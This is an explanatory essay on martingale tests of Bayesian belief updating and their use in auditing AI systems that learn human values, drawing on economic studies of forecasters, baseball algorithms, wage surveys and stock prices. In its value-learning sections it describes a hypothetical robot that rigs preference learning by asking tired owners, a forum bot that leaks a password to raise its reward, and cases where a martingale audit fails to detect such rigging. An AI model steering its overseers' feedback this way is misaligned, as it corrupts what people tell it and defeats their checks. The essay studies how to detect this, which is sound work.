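# Testing whether an AI's evolving beliefs about human values obey martingale constraints

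## What the martingale constraint says, and why it matters for learning values

In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The standard example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games. The beliefs of an ideally rational learner are also a martingale. If the learner gives a proposition a probability of 60% today, the probability it expects to give tomorrow is, on average, also 60%. The probability may jump to 80% or drop to 30%, but if the learner expected it to rise on average, it should have raised it already.

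*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), a paper on the foundations of Bayesian statistics, credits the comparison with a fair game to Bruno de Finetti and cites later statements of the rule by Goldstein and van Fraassen in the 1980s. Economists have since turned the rule into statistical tests. The tests need only a record of someone's changing probabilities, so an outsider can run them without seeing the evidence or knowing the right answer. That makes them attractive for checking AI systems that learn what people want, where the right answer is also unknown. If such a system can score better under some answers than under others, a predictable movement of its beliefs towards the higher-scoring answers would be a warning sign. There appears to be no published audit of a working value-learning system using these tests. The existing work consists of theory and measurements on people,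 markets and language models.

### Why the expected change is zero

A belief here is a probability, a number between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to some proposition $x$. Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change it. The agent starts with a prior belief $p$, and it also has a view of how likely each possible piece of evidence, or signal, would be if $x$ were true and if $x$ were false. When signal $s$ arrives, the agent's new belief, the posterior, is

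$$P(x\mid s)=\frac{p\,P(s\mid x)}{P(s)}.$$

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) work through a simple case in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. An agent starts with a belief of 1/2 that $x$ is true, then sees a signal that comes up "high" with probability 3/4 if $x$ is true and 1/4 if $x$ is false. A high signal raises the belief to 3/4, and a low one lowers it to 1/4. The agent thinks the two signals are equally likely, so the average of its possible next beliefs is 1/2, where it started.

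The balance also holds one step later, though less obviously. Suppose the first signal was high and the belief now stands at 3/4. The agent expects a second high signal with probability 5/8, so it thinks further support for $x$ is more likely than not. But another high signal would raise the belief to 9/10, while a low one would return it to 1/2. The expected belief is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as the current one. A Bayesian's belief moves more on surprising news than on likely news, in exactly the proportion that makes the expected change zero.

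The general proof takes one line. Weight each possible posterior by the probability of the signal that would produce it:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s)=\sum_s P(x\text{ and }s)=P(x)=p.$$

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the signals will arrive. The argument applies to evidence of any kind or strength, whether or not later signals are related to earlier ones.

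Now let $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ be a belief stream, the sequence of probabilities that one agent gives to one fixed proposition over time. Pick any quantity $f_t$ that is already known at time $t$, before the next change in belief. Then

$$E\big[f_t\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)\big]=0.$$

Once the history up to $t$ is known, $f_t$ is a fixed number multiplying a change whose average is zero, so the product also averages zero, both for each history and across all of them. Economists call $f_t$ an instrument. Every martingale test amounts to choosing an instrument and checking whether the average product is too far from zero to be chance. Setting $f_t=1$ tests for drift, where beliefs move on average towards one particular answer. Setting $f_t$ to the previous change in belief tests whether changes tend to reverse or continue. Augenblick and Rabin use $2p_t-1$, which detects a tendency to fall back towards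 1/2, and *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of language models, uses the prior belief.

The choice of instrument matters because each one detects only some faults. If a forecaster went from 1/2 to 3/4 every time, the drift test would quickly detect the drift. Augenblick and Rabin's instrument equals zero at 1/2, so their statistic would be exactly zero on the same data.

### Learning what people want

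Writing human values directly into a program is very hard. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an alternative, in which an agent learns its values from its programmers, other people or its surroundings. Such a value learner is uncertain what people want, updates on evidence about it, and acts on its updated beliefs. Armstrong points out that the agent already has values while it is learning its future ones, and that these can give it a motive to manipulate the learning.

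The motive is strongest when an agent learns and acts at the same time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are learning a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) while already trying to score well by it. Human feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimise, because it determines which rule the agent will be scored by.

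Suppose a household robot has to find out whether its owner prefers quick dinners or elaborate ones. It earns credit for satisfying whichever preference it settles on, and quick dinners are easier to cook well. It can ask on Sunday morning, when owners give a considered answer, or on Friday night after work, when nearly everyone says "quick". If the robot takes the answer at face value, it can expect more credit by asking on Friday. It then influences what it learns entirely through its choice of when to ask, without lying or ignoring evidence.

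This is rigging. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when its expected conclusion depends on the agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *rigging is a form of wireheading*, an informal post on the same idea, describes a cruder case in which a bot guards the private part of an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter. Users are entitled to enter if they know a password, so the bot can raise its reward by giving the password away. Unlike the robot, which distorts its reading of a preference, the bot changes the fact it is supposed to check.

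*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* applies the martingale rule to such systems. If an agent thinks two candidate sets of values are equally likely to be correct, its expected future estimate must also give them equal probability. The agent may seek information, but it may not bias the direction in which that information will move its estimate. This resembles the ordinary rule for beliefs, but whether every Bayesian value learner obeys it depends on which average "expected" refers to.

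### Three averages

**The learner's own expectations.** The one-line proof above weights each signal by the probability the learner assigns to it. Under that weighting, the expected change in belief is zero for any Bayesian, however wrong its picture of the world. An auditor sees only the belief the learner actually forms next, not the probabilities in the learner's model or the posteriors that other signals would have produced.

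An auditor gathers many belief streams and averages the observed changes. This average is zero only if the learner's probabilities are also right about the world, so Augenblick and Rabin assume a prior that matches the objective frequency with which the proposition is true. Suppose the learner from before, with its prior of 1/2 and its signal that is right three quarters of the time, meets propositions that are in fact true 80% of the time. High signals now arrive in 65% of cases, and the average belief after one signal is 0.65 × 3/4 + 0.35 × 1/4 = 0.575, an upward drift of 0.075. With more evidence, the average will keep rising towards 0.8. The learner is updating correctly, and the drift comes from correcting a mistaken prior.

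Mistaken ideas about the evidence have the same effect, and it can be more dramatic. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) constructs a learner whose belief in a proposition starts at 1/2 and only ever rises, to 0.8 in a quarter of cases and to certainty in the rest. Molavi shows that this learner need not be irrational. Suppose it thought there was a 43.75% chance of a third signal that would refute the proposition, but that signal never occurs. The learner then expected a posterior of 0.8 with probability 31.25%, 1 with probability 25% and 0 with probability 43.75%, and these average exactly 1/2.

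A failed test over real cases therefore has two possible causes: the learner does not update by Bayes' rule, or it does so with a wrong model of its evidence. Molavi proves that an observer who knows nothing about that model can hardly ever tell the two apart. When there are finitely many possibilities, the only definite sign of non-Bayesian updating is a probability that rises from zero. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, extends the analysis and concludes that many updating rules that look non-Bayesian are indistinguishable from Bayes' rule applied to a wrong model. If an experimenter generates the signals and tells the subjects how, a wrong model is a much less plausible explanation, so a failed martingale test is again good evidence that the subjects do not update by Bayes' rule.

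If the household robot's beliefs drift towards "quick" across a thousand homes, the robot may be steering those beliefs, or its designers may have underestimated how many people like quick dinners.

**Different policies.** Rigging concerns how the learner's average conclusion would change if it acted differently, which neither of those averages measures. Suppose half of all owners prefer quick dinners. On Sunday, everyone answers accurately. On Friday, everyone who prefers quick dinners says so, but so do four in five of the others, so 90% of owners say "quick". A robot that takes answers at face value will conclude "quick" 50% of the time if it asks on Sunday and 90% of the time if it asks on Friday. Its expected conclusion depends on its policy, so the process is riggable.

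A second robot treats the preference as a fact about the owner and knows how tired people talk. If the owner says "quick" on Friday, its belief in "quick" rises only to 5/9, because that answer was likely either way. If the owner says "elaborate", the belief drops to 0. The average is 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 1/2, the same as on Sunday. Asking on Friday gives this robot less information than asking on Sunday, and doesn't shift its belief in either direction on average.

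A rigged learner can still have beliefs that form a martingale. Suppose the face-value robot has decided to ask on Friday, and its reported belief is the probability that it will conclude "quick". Before the question, it reports 0.9. Afterwards, it reports 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9, so the drift test detects nothing. If the robot had reported 1/2 right up to the question, the same test would have found an average jump of 0.4. Whether a martingale test catches rigging therefore depends on whether the belief already takes the plan to rig into account when the record begins. Armstrong and colleagues show that for an unriggable process the expected conclusion is a martingale whatever the agent does next. The face-value robot meets the martingale condition only after its plan is fixed, so a record made under a single plan cannot distinguish its learning process from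 an unriggable one.

### Why one case proves little

Averaging over many cases is also necessary because the proposition in any one case is either true or false, and a perfect Bayesian's beliefs drift towards the truth.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, put this in terms of two people. Alice is an ordinary Bayesian who expects no drift in her belief. Carroll already knows that the proposition is true, and he expects Alice's belief to rise. Both are right. Call Alice's next belief $Q$. By Bayes' rule, when the proposition is true, each value $q$ of her next belief is $q/p$ times as probable as Alice herself thinks it is. High values therefore turn up more often than she expects and low values less often. Multiplying by $q$ and summing gives

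$$E[Q\mid x\text{ true}]=\frac{E[Q^2]}{p}=p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{p}.$$

In the running example, $Q$ is 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/16 and the drift is 1/16 ÷ 1/2 = 0.125. If the proposition is true, the expected belief is 0.625 after one signal and 0.7 after two. If it is false, the expected belief after one signal is 0.375. The average over equal numbers of true and false cases is 1/2.

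A single stream can also move away from the truth. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives the example of a die that Alice thinks has a 10% chance of being loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 and a fair one with probability 1/6. If the die is loaded, one throw will lower her suspicion four times out of five, to about 9.6%. A five raises it to about 11.8%, so her expected posterior is 10.064%, slightly above the 10% she started with. The paper traces the underlying result back through the statistician I. J. Good to Alan Turing.

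With more than two possible answers, even the direction in which the average belief moves is no longer a reliable sign of whether an answer is true. In a second paper titled *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that the expected belief in a false hypothesis can rise, fall and rise again as evidence accumulates, even with repeated coin tosses. This can happen when the false hypothesis closely resembles the true one. A value learner choosing among many similar reward functions could therefore drift towards a wrong one for a while even if its reasoning is sound.

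An auditor should therefore expect an honest learner's beliefs to climb steadily towards "quick dinners" in a home whose owner likes them. The auditor also must not choose cases by their outcome, because keeping only the homes where "quick" turned out to be correct puts the auditor in Carroll's position and makes every sound learner in the sample appear biased.

### What a pass leaves open

If the learner's model of its evidence is right, obeying the martingale rule is necessary for rationality but not sufficient. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, states the converse, that any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some signal. That signal need not be the one the learner received. For example, a program that sees no evidence and moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 on a coin flip produces the same beliefs, with the same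 frequencies, as the Bayesian in the running example.

Augenblick and Rabin list further ways to pass undeservedly. A person who ignores some of the evidence will pass, since their beliefs are those of a Bayesian who never received it. When an auditor pools the data, opposite faults can cancel out, such as overreaction early on and underreaction later. As a partial remedy, they suggest adding the true outcome to the end of each stream. This exposes the coin-flipping program, because its beliefs of 3/4 come true only half the time, so the last step is downward on average. Elections and ball games supply such an outcome, but questions about what a person really wants seldom do, so value learners usually lack one of the best safeguards against passing undeservedly.

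*learning desiderata* separates unbiased learning from two other requirements for a value learner, wanting to learn at all and learning safely. A system that never asks a question satisfies the martingale constraint because its belief never changes. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* lists actions that all satisfy the constraint, including asking casually, asking emphatically, and building a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other.

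## People forecasting world events and an algorithm forecasting baseball

When a Bayesian's beliefs move, she should on average become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test. If a forecaster's probability for an election result swings back and forth for months without settling, she is probably reacting to noise. A forecaster who becomes nearly certain after hardly any movement is also suspect.

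*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) applies the test to volunteers forecasting world events, an algorithm forecasting baseball games and a betting market. The figures below come from the paper's 2019 draft.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement is the sum of squared changes in a belief stream:

$$m=\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2.$$

Uncertainty at any moment is $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 1/4, when the belief is 1/2 and is zero when the person is certain. Uncertainty reduction, $r$, is the drop in $p(1-p)$ between two dates, and it is negative if the person ends up less certain. Excess movement is $m-r$.

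Augenblick and Rabin give the example of Abigail, whose probability for a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then back to 44%. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. Her uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so her uncertainty reduction is about −0.02 and her excess movement is about 0.23. She has changed her mind a lot and is no surer than when she started. This could happen to a Bayesian by chance in a single case, but a Bayesian's excess movement averages zero over many cases.

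To see why, take one step from a belief $p$ to a belief $q$. Expanding the squares and cancelling gives

$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q).$$

The factor $2p-1$ is an instrument, so the right-hand side averages to zero for a Bayesian. Summing over the steps shows that a Bayesian's expected movement equals their expected uncertainty reduction over any period and for any kind of evidence.

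The right-hand side of the formula is positive if the next belief is lower when $p$ is above 1/2, or higher when $p$ is below 1/2. Positive excess movement therefore means that beliefs tend to move towards 1/2, and negative excess movement means that they tend to move away from it.

If a stream ends with the person learning the truth, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement equals the initial uncertainty $p_0(1-p_0)$. Suppose someone watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and starts with a belief of 1/4 that both will be heads. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 1/2, and the second coin then sends it to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

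Showing both coins at once would make the individual streams look quite different. The belief would jump to 1 a quarter of the time, with movement 9/16, and otherwise drop to 0, with movement 1/16. The average movement would still be 3/16. For the same reason, the expected movement doesn't depend on how often someone records the beliefs, which is convenient when people report them at irregular intervals.

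The changes must be squared because, if movement were the sum of the absolute changes, a Bayesian who received a long series of very weak signals could accumulate any amount of movement.

### From one stream to many

A single stream is sometimes enough to reject Bayesian updating. Under Bayesian updating, a stream that starts at 1/2 and ends with the truth has an average movement of 1/4, and movement is never negative. The chance that movement exceeds 5 is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. In general, the cutoff at the 5% level is $p_0(1-p_0)/0.05$.

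A belief would have to swing between 10% and 90% about eight times to reach a movement of 5. Augenblick and Rabin also bound the variance of movement, which lowers the cutoff to 2.69, or about four such swings. A more complicated proof lowers it to 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the real limit is around 1.31. All these cutoffs allow for the worst possible kind of evidence. With a long series of signals that are each right three quarters of the time, only 5% of Bayesian streams would have movement above about 0.65.

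The movement from one dramatic upset is far below the proven cutoffs. A post on a statistics blog, *2015-vintage replication-crisis-era junk science floats into the news*, discusses an NBA final in which ESPN's live algorithm gave the Spurs a 99.6% chance of winning a game they lost. Even if the probability had fallen to zero in a single step, that step would have added only 0.99 to the movement. As the post points out, an event with a 0.4% chance should happen once in 250 times, and a season has many more games than that.

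There is no matching cutoff for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next 100 days, and he has a 1/2 chance of avoiding one. If he does, even a perfect Bayesian's belief that he will win rises from 1/2 to 1 in 100 tiny steps, for a total movement of only about 0.003.

The main test therefore pools changes from many streams. For $n$ one-step changes, let $\bar m$ and $\bar r$ be the average movement and uncertainty reduction per change, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the differences between them. The test statistic is

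$$Z=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar m-\bar r)}{s}.$$

In large samples of Bayesian beliefs, $Z$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is grounds to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level. Augenblick and Rabin also report the normalised statistic $\bar m/\bar r$, which should be close to 1 for Bayesian beliefs. A value of 1.2 means that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

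The normal approximation can fail badly. The politician's 100 days include 99 small changes that all have negative excess movement, and a naive test would treat them as overwhelming evidence against the observer. A large number of observations therefore does not make the test reliable, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement across all streams is at least 3. Streams that start at 1/2 and end with the truth known contribute 1/4 each on average, so about 12 of them are enough.

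They chose the figure by simulating over 300,000 mixtures of Bayesian belief changes. When total movement was at least 3, the test wrongly rejected less than 10% of samples in 97% of the mixtures. The figure is only a rule of thumb, because a separate simulation with signals that were right 95% of the time had a higher error rate. Thirty streams in that simulation have an expected total movement of about 7.5, but the test still wrongly rejected 15% of samples of that size.

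### Which errors push the statistic up or down

Augenblick and Rabin model four common errors by changing two exponents in Bayes' rule. If the odds of a belief are $p/(1-p)$, a Bayesian multiplies her current odds by the likelihood ratio of the new signal, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the proposition is true than if it is false. A biased person instead computes

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}.$$

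If $\alpha$ is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she already believed, which is base-rate neglect. If $\alpha$ is above 1, she gives it too much weight, which they treat as a form of confirmation bias. She overreacts to the signal if $\beta$ is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1.

In their example, a person has a correct prior of 1/5 and receives a signal that is right 4/5 of the time. The signal is supporting with probability 0.32, so the averages in the table weight the two possible resulting beliefs by 0.32 and 0.68.

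| Updating | Belief after a supporting signal | Belief after an opposing signal | Average next belief | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1/2 | 1/17 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect ($\alpha=1/2$) | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.289 | +0.053 |
| Overreaction ($\beta=2$) | 4/5 | 1/65 | 0.266 | +0.040 |
| Underreaction ($\beta=1/2$) | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.182 | −0.011 |
| Confirmation bias ($\alpha=2$) | 1/5 | 1/65 | 0.074 | −0.075 |

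Base-rate neglect means forgetting part of the prior, so when the prior is low, every later belief is too high. Overreaction exaggerates signals in both directions, but someone whose belief is at 1/5 has much more room to rise than to fall, so exaggerating a supporting signal moves the belief further than exaggerating an opposing one.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that these signs hold for any single signal when the prior is correct and differs from 1/2. For a series of signals with a prior of 1/2, they prove the same for overreaction and underreaction of any size, but for the other two errors only when they are strong.

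The size of the statistic is a poor guide to the size of the error. In a simulation with 20 signals before the truth was revealed, setting $\beta$ to 1.25 gave a normalised statistic of 1.27, so the two numbers nearly match for overreaction. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 gave 2.44, because a person who keeps forgetting never settles on a belief. Confirmation bias had a much weaker effect, with an $\alpha$ of 1.25 giving 0.90.

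The sign also can't be used to distinguish overreaction from base-rate neglect. An experimenter who knows the correct beliefs can tell them apart by comparing people with a Bayesian. People who overreact change their beliefs more and become more certain, while people who neglect base rates eventually change their beliefs more but end up less certain.

Adding the true outcome to the end of each stream can reverse the sign of the statistic for someone with confirmation bias. A person with a strong bias often becomes very sure of the wrong answer, so the last jump to the truth is very large and makes her total movement too high. An auditor who sees positive excess movement in streams that end with the truth therefore can't rule out confirmation bias.

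### What the test catches and what it misses

To measure power, the probability that a test detects a real fault, Augenblick and Rabin simulated learners who start at 1/2 and receive 100 signals, each right 75% of the time. They compared their test with the drift test and an autocorrelation test, which checks whether the last change in belief predicts the next one. The table gives the percentage of samples each test rejected, for samples of 10, 30 and 100 streams.

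| Learner | Excess movement | Autocorrelation, one step back | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, correct prior | 6 / 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 / 5 | 6 / 5 / 5 |
| Underreaction ($\beta=0.85$) | 13 / 25 / 63 | 8 / 8 / 14 | 9 / 8 / 8 |
| Overreaction ($\beta=1.2$) | 10 / 23 / 62 | 7 / 8 / 14 | 4 / 3 / 3 |
| Base-rate neglect ($\alpha=0.95$) | 9 / 25 / 70 | 7 / 10 / 24 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Confirmation bias ($\alpha=1.2$) | 38 / 76 / 100 | 23 / 43 / 87 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
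| Bayesian, prior of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 5 / 5 / 6 | 7 / 6 / 6 | 11 / 20 / 52 |

The excess-movement test is clearly the best of the three at detecting the four biases, though it needs around 100 streams to have a good chance of finding the milder ones. The drift test is nearly useless here because the biases affect both answers equally, so errors towards one answer cancel errors towards the other.

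The last row shows the reverse. A Bayesian who starts at 0.6 when only half the propositions are true will drift downwards by 0.1 on average. With 100 streams, the drift test detects this 52% of the time, while the excess-movement test rejects 6% of samples, about as many as it would if nothing were wrong. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this insensitivity to bad priors may be an advantage for researchers who care more about faulty reasoning. But it is a serious weakness for someone trying to detect a learner that leans towards one answer.

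This weakness comes from the measure itself, which can average to zero even when every belief moves in the same direction. Suppose an auditor examines equal numbers of beliefs at 0.3 and 0.7, and all of them rise by 0.1. Each rise from 0.3 contributes +0.04 because it moves towards 1/2, while each rise from 0.7 contributes −0.04 because it moves away, so the average is zero.

The instrument is zero at exactly 1/2, so no error in a move from there, whatever its size or direction, can affect the statistic.

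This is a problem for auditing value learners, because a system with two candidate answers and no evidence would naturally start at 1/2. The household robot that takes its tired owner's Friday answer at face value goes from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, so movement and uncertainty reduction are both 1/4 in every home. The excess-movement test would give exactly zero for any number of homes, and only the drift test would reveal the robot's lean towards "quick".

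Augenblick and Rabin mention an alternative for cases where the auditor can guess which belief a biased learner favours. It replaces 1/2 with that favoured belief, $p^*$, so the instrument becomes $p-p^*$. They expect it to have more power against motivated beliefs, but the auditor must know what the answers mean to the learner. For the robot, $p^*$ would be certainty that the owner wants quick dinners, and the instrument would start at −1/2 instead of 0.

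*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives some theoretical support for using more than one test. It models a learner who doesn't fully trust the source of her evidence, and proves that her beliefs can violate the martingale rule in one of three ways: they drift towards one answer, become more extreme on average, or become less extreme on average. Excess movement responds to changes in how extreme beliefs are, but an auditor needs another test to detect drift.

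### Forecasters who change their minds too much

Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2014 in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. The organisers recruited the volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and encouraged them to update their forecasts. They paid volunteers for taking part but did not reward accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin added the true outcome to the end of each stream of forecasts, which gave them 593,218 beliefs from 3,408 people about 291 events.

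Average excess movement was 0.0137 per change, compared with an average uncertainty reduction of 0.0683. The normalised statistic was therefore 1.20, or 20% too much movement, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. Forecasters react to the same news, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than the total count. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for correlation within each person's forecasts and within each event, and $Z$ was still above 4. The draft gives it as 4.04 in the text and 4.22 in the table. Leaving out the true outcomes raised the normalised statistic to 1.32.

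The tendency also persisted within individuals. A Bayesian's excess movement in one period should not predict her excess movement in the next, but the correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.23. Giving more weight to people with more forecasts raised it to 0.55, and among people with an above-average number of forecasts it was 0.71.

Random errors in the reported probabilities are one possible explanation for the excess movement, since they add excess movement equal to twice their variance. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) raises the same problem when applying the test to language models. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a belief of 1/2, which they consider implausibly large. The persistence is weaker evidence against this explanation, because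 a careless reporter would presumably stay careless all year.

Overconfident priors are harder to dismiss, because a Bayesian who starts out too sure will on average move back towards 1/2 as evidence arrives, and this counts as excess movement even though her updating is sound. In the simulation with 20 signals, a normalised statistic of 1.20 would correspond to either overreaction with $\beta$ around 1.2 or very slight base-rate neglect with $\alpha$ just under 0.95. Although the tournament data are good evidence that these forecasters' beliefs moved too much, they provide weak evidence about the cause.

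The average may also hide errors in both directions. An experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. If the forecasters did the same, the two errors would partly cancel, and 1.20 would understate how far their updating was from Bayes' rule.

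### A baseball algorithm that is slightly too calm

FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its algorithm finds games from roughly the previous ten years that reached a similar situation, based on details such as the inning and the number of outs, and calculates how often teams in that position won. In a 2008 game, for example, a home run that tied the score raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%.

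Augenblick and Rabin collected these probabilities for 11,753 games from the 2006 to 2010 seasons. (The number of probabilities is 937,836 in the draft's text and 926,083 in its table.) Total movement was 2,724, or 0.232 per game. The probabilities start near 1/2, so average movement per game should have been close to 0.25. The normalised statistic was 0.931, meaning about 7% too little movement. This deviation is much smaller than the forecasters', but the evidence for it is much stronger because there are so many separate games ($|Z| = 9.4$).

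They offer several possible explanations. Baseball may have changed over the ten years. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm will keep giving them 90%, and the probability will rise to 100% every time. The supply of past games is also limited, so if the algorithm defines situations very narrowly, it will find few matching games and its estimates will jump around at random.

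If the algorithm defines game situations too broadly, it will discard information that it has already used. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time overall. An algorithm that looks only at the current score will lower its forecast from 100% to 75% when a team leading 2–0 gives up a run, although that team is still certain to win.

Only the change in baseball, as Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it, would make the algorithm's probabilities move too little, since random jumps and the drop from 100% to 75% both add movement. But they also describe the algorithm as well calibrated, meaning that teams it gives a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. Outdated probabilities would also worsen its calibration, so this explanation fits only if the effect was too small to notice. The cause of the missing 7% remains unclear.

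A well-calibrated forecaster can still fail the test, because calibration compares each belief with the outcome and ignores how the beliefs relate to each other. Augenblick and Rabin give the extreme case of someone who remembers only the latest signal. If her signals are right three quarters of the time and both answers are equally common, her beliefs will always be 3/4 or 1/4, and they will be perfectly calibrated. But they will keep switching between those values, so her excess movement will grow without limit.

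FanGraphs' algorithm has no stake in who wins, yet it failed the test decisively, so a large $Z$ from an AI system would not be evidence of a motive either. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to balance than the forecasters' or FanGraphs' predictions. *CruxBench* (2026) used a different check on 2,088 pairs of prices from the prediction market Polymarket and found that later prices matched earlier ones on average.

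### Wage expectations

Brown and Chan (2025) report a much larger violation in *How Much Can I Make?*, using a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks a representative sample of Americans about the wages they expect. Respondents answer up to three times, four months apart. They name the best salary offer they expect in the next four months, then divide 100% probability among six salary ranges around that figure.

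The salary figure alone would not have been enough for the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian if sufficiently extreme outcomes are possible. Probabilities avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. When a question has more than two possible answers, the test adds up movement and uncertainty reduction over all of them. An expected score alone would likewise not be enough to test a value learner, which would also have to report its probabilities for each reward function.

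Among 2,456 people, movement averaged 0.936 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181, so movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction. The figure for the geopolitical forecasters is 120%, which Brown and Chan cite as the highest in the published version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper. When Brown and Chan merged the six ranges into two, for a fairer comparison with yes-or-no questions, their figure rose to 566%. Whether people had received a job offer made little difference.

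The figure is high mainly because people often came to expect salaries they had previously ruled out. In 22% to 37% of observations, depending on how much probability counts as "likely", a salary range went from zero probability to likely by a later survey.

Wrong priors could account for some of this, as Brown and Chan acknowledge. In their example, Bayesians give a 70% probability to something that is true half the time, and then learn the truth. Their beliefs move by 0.29 on average while uncertainty falls by 0.21, so movement is 138% of uncertainty reduction. That is far below 518%, even though a prior that is wrong by 20 percentage points is a big mistake.

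Another difficulty is that "the next four months" means a different period in each survey. Brown and Chan show that the martingale rule still applies if the distribution of offers open to each person stays the same. They found no significant change in the offers people reported, but only 282 people reported offers in more than one survey, and there was too little data to check whether any individual's prospects had changed.

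Brown and Chan also simulated random error in the answers and found that respondents would have to misplace 116 percentage points of probability across the six ranges, out of a possible 200, for error alone to explain the result. They judge this unlikely, but the survey's design makes such large errors easier to make than they might seem. Each middle range is as wide as 10% of the salary the respondent names, so naming a salary 10% higher and spreading the probabilities in the same way moves them all up by about one range. For one respondent whose answers they print as an example, this would shift about 80 percentage points, and naming a salary 20% higher would shift about 140.

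Most respondents had jobs and were not looking for new ones. If many of them guessed casually, and guessed 15% higher or lower four months later, those changes could account for much of the excess movement even if the respondents had not learned or forgotten anything. The 518% is therefore weaker evidence of faulty updating than the forecasters' 120%.

Brown and Chan also found that people raised their expectations more after better-than-expected offers than they lowered them after disappointing ones, relative to the size of the surprise. This asymmetry resembles the fault that an auditor of a value learner would most want to find, in which beliefs respond more readily to welcome evidence. Brown and Chan had to compare people's answers with the offers they actually received to detect it, because excess movement doesn't show which answer beliefs are leaning towards.

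## Betting markets and stock options

The geopolitical forecasters and the people in the wage survey stated their probabilities, but traders state only what they are willing to pay. Anyone testing a market for Bayesian updating must therefore first turn its prices into beliefs, a step economists have argued about for more than forty years. This step also matters for value learners, because many AI systems produce scores rather than probabilities.

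### Shiller's variance bound

The argument began with share prices. In the simplest theory of a rational stock market, a share is worth the sum of its future dividends, with later dividends discounted at a constant rate because people prefer to have money sooner. Nobody knows the future dividends, so the price $P_t$ should be the best available forecast of that sum.

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, compared prices with what the shares turned out to be worth. Let $V_t$ be this hindsight value, the discounted sum of the dividends that companies actually paid after date $t$. If $P_t$ is the best forecast of $V_t$, the error $V_t-P_t$ must be uncorrelated with the price. Otherwise, anyone could improve the forecast, for example by marking down high prices. This is the instrument rule again, with the price itself as the instrument.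 Since the hindsight value is the price plus an uncorrelated error, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\mathrm{Var}(P)+\mathrm{Var}(V-P)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}(P).$$

A rational price should therefore vary less than the value it forecasts, and the same is true of beliefs. In the running example, the proposition is true (1) or false (0) with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. After one signal, the Bayesian's belief is either 3/4 or 1/4, so its variance is 1/16. The other 3/16 is the variance of the error, the uncertainty that remains after the signal.

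Share prices broke the rule by a wide margin. Shiller removed inflation and long-run growth from the Standard and Poor's index for 1871 to 1979, and found a standard deviation of 50.1 for the price and 9.0 for the hindsight value. For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Prices varied more than five times as much as the rule allows in the first case, and more than thirteen times as much in the second. Dividends were too steady to justify such swings. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the Standard and Poor's shares were far below trend in only four years, by 10% to 25%.

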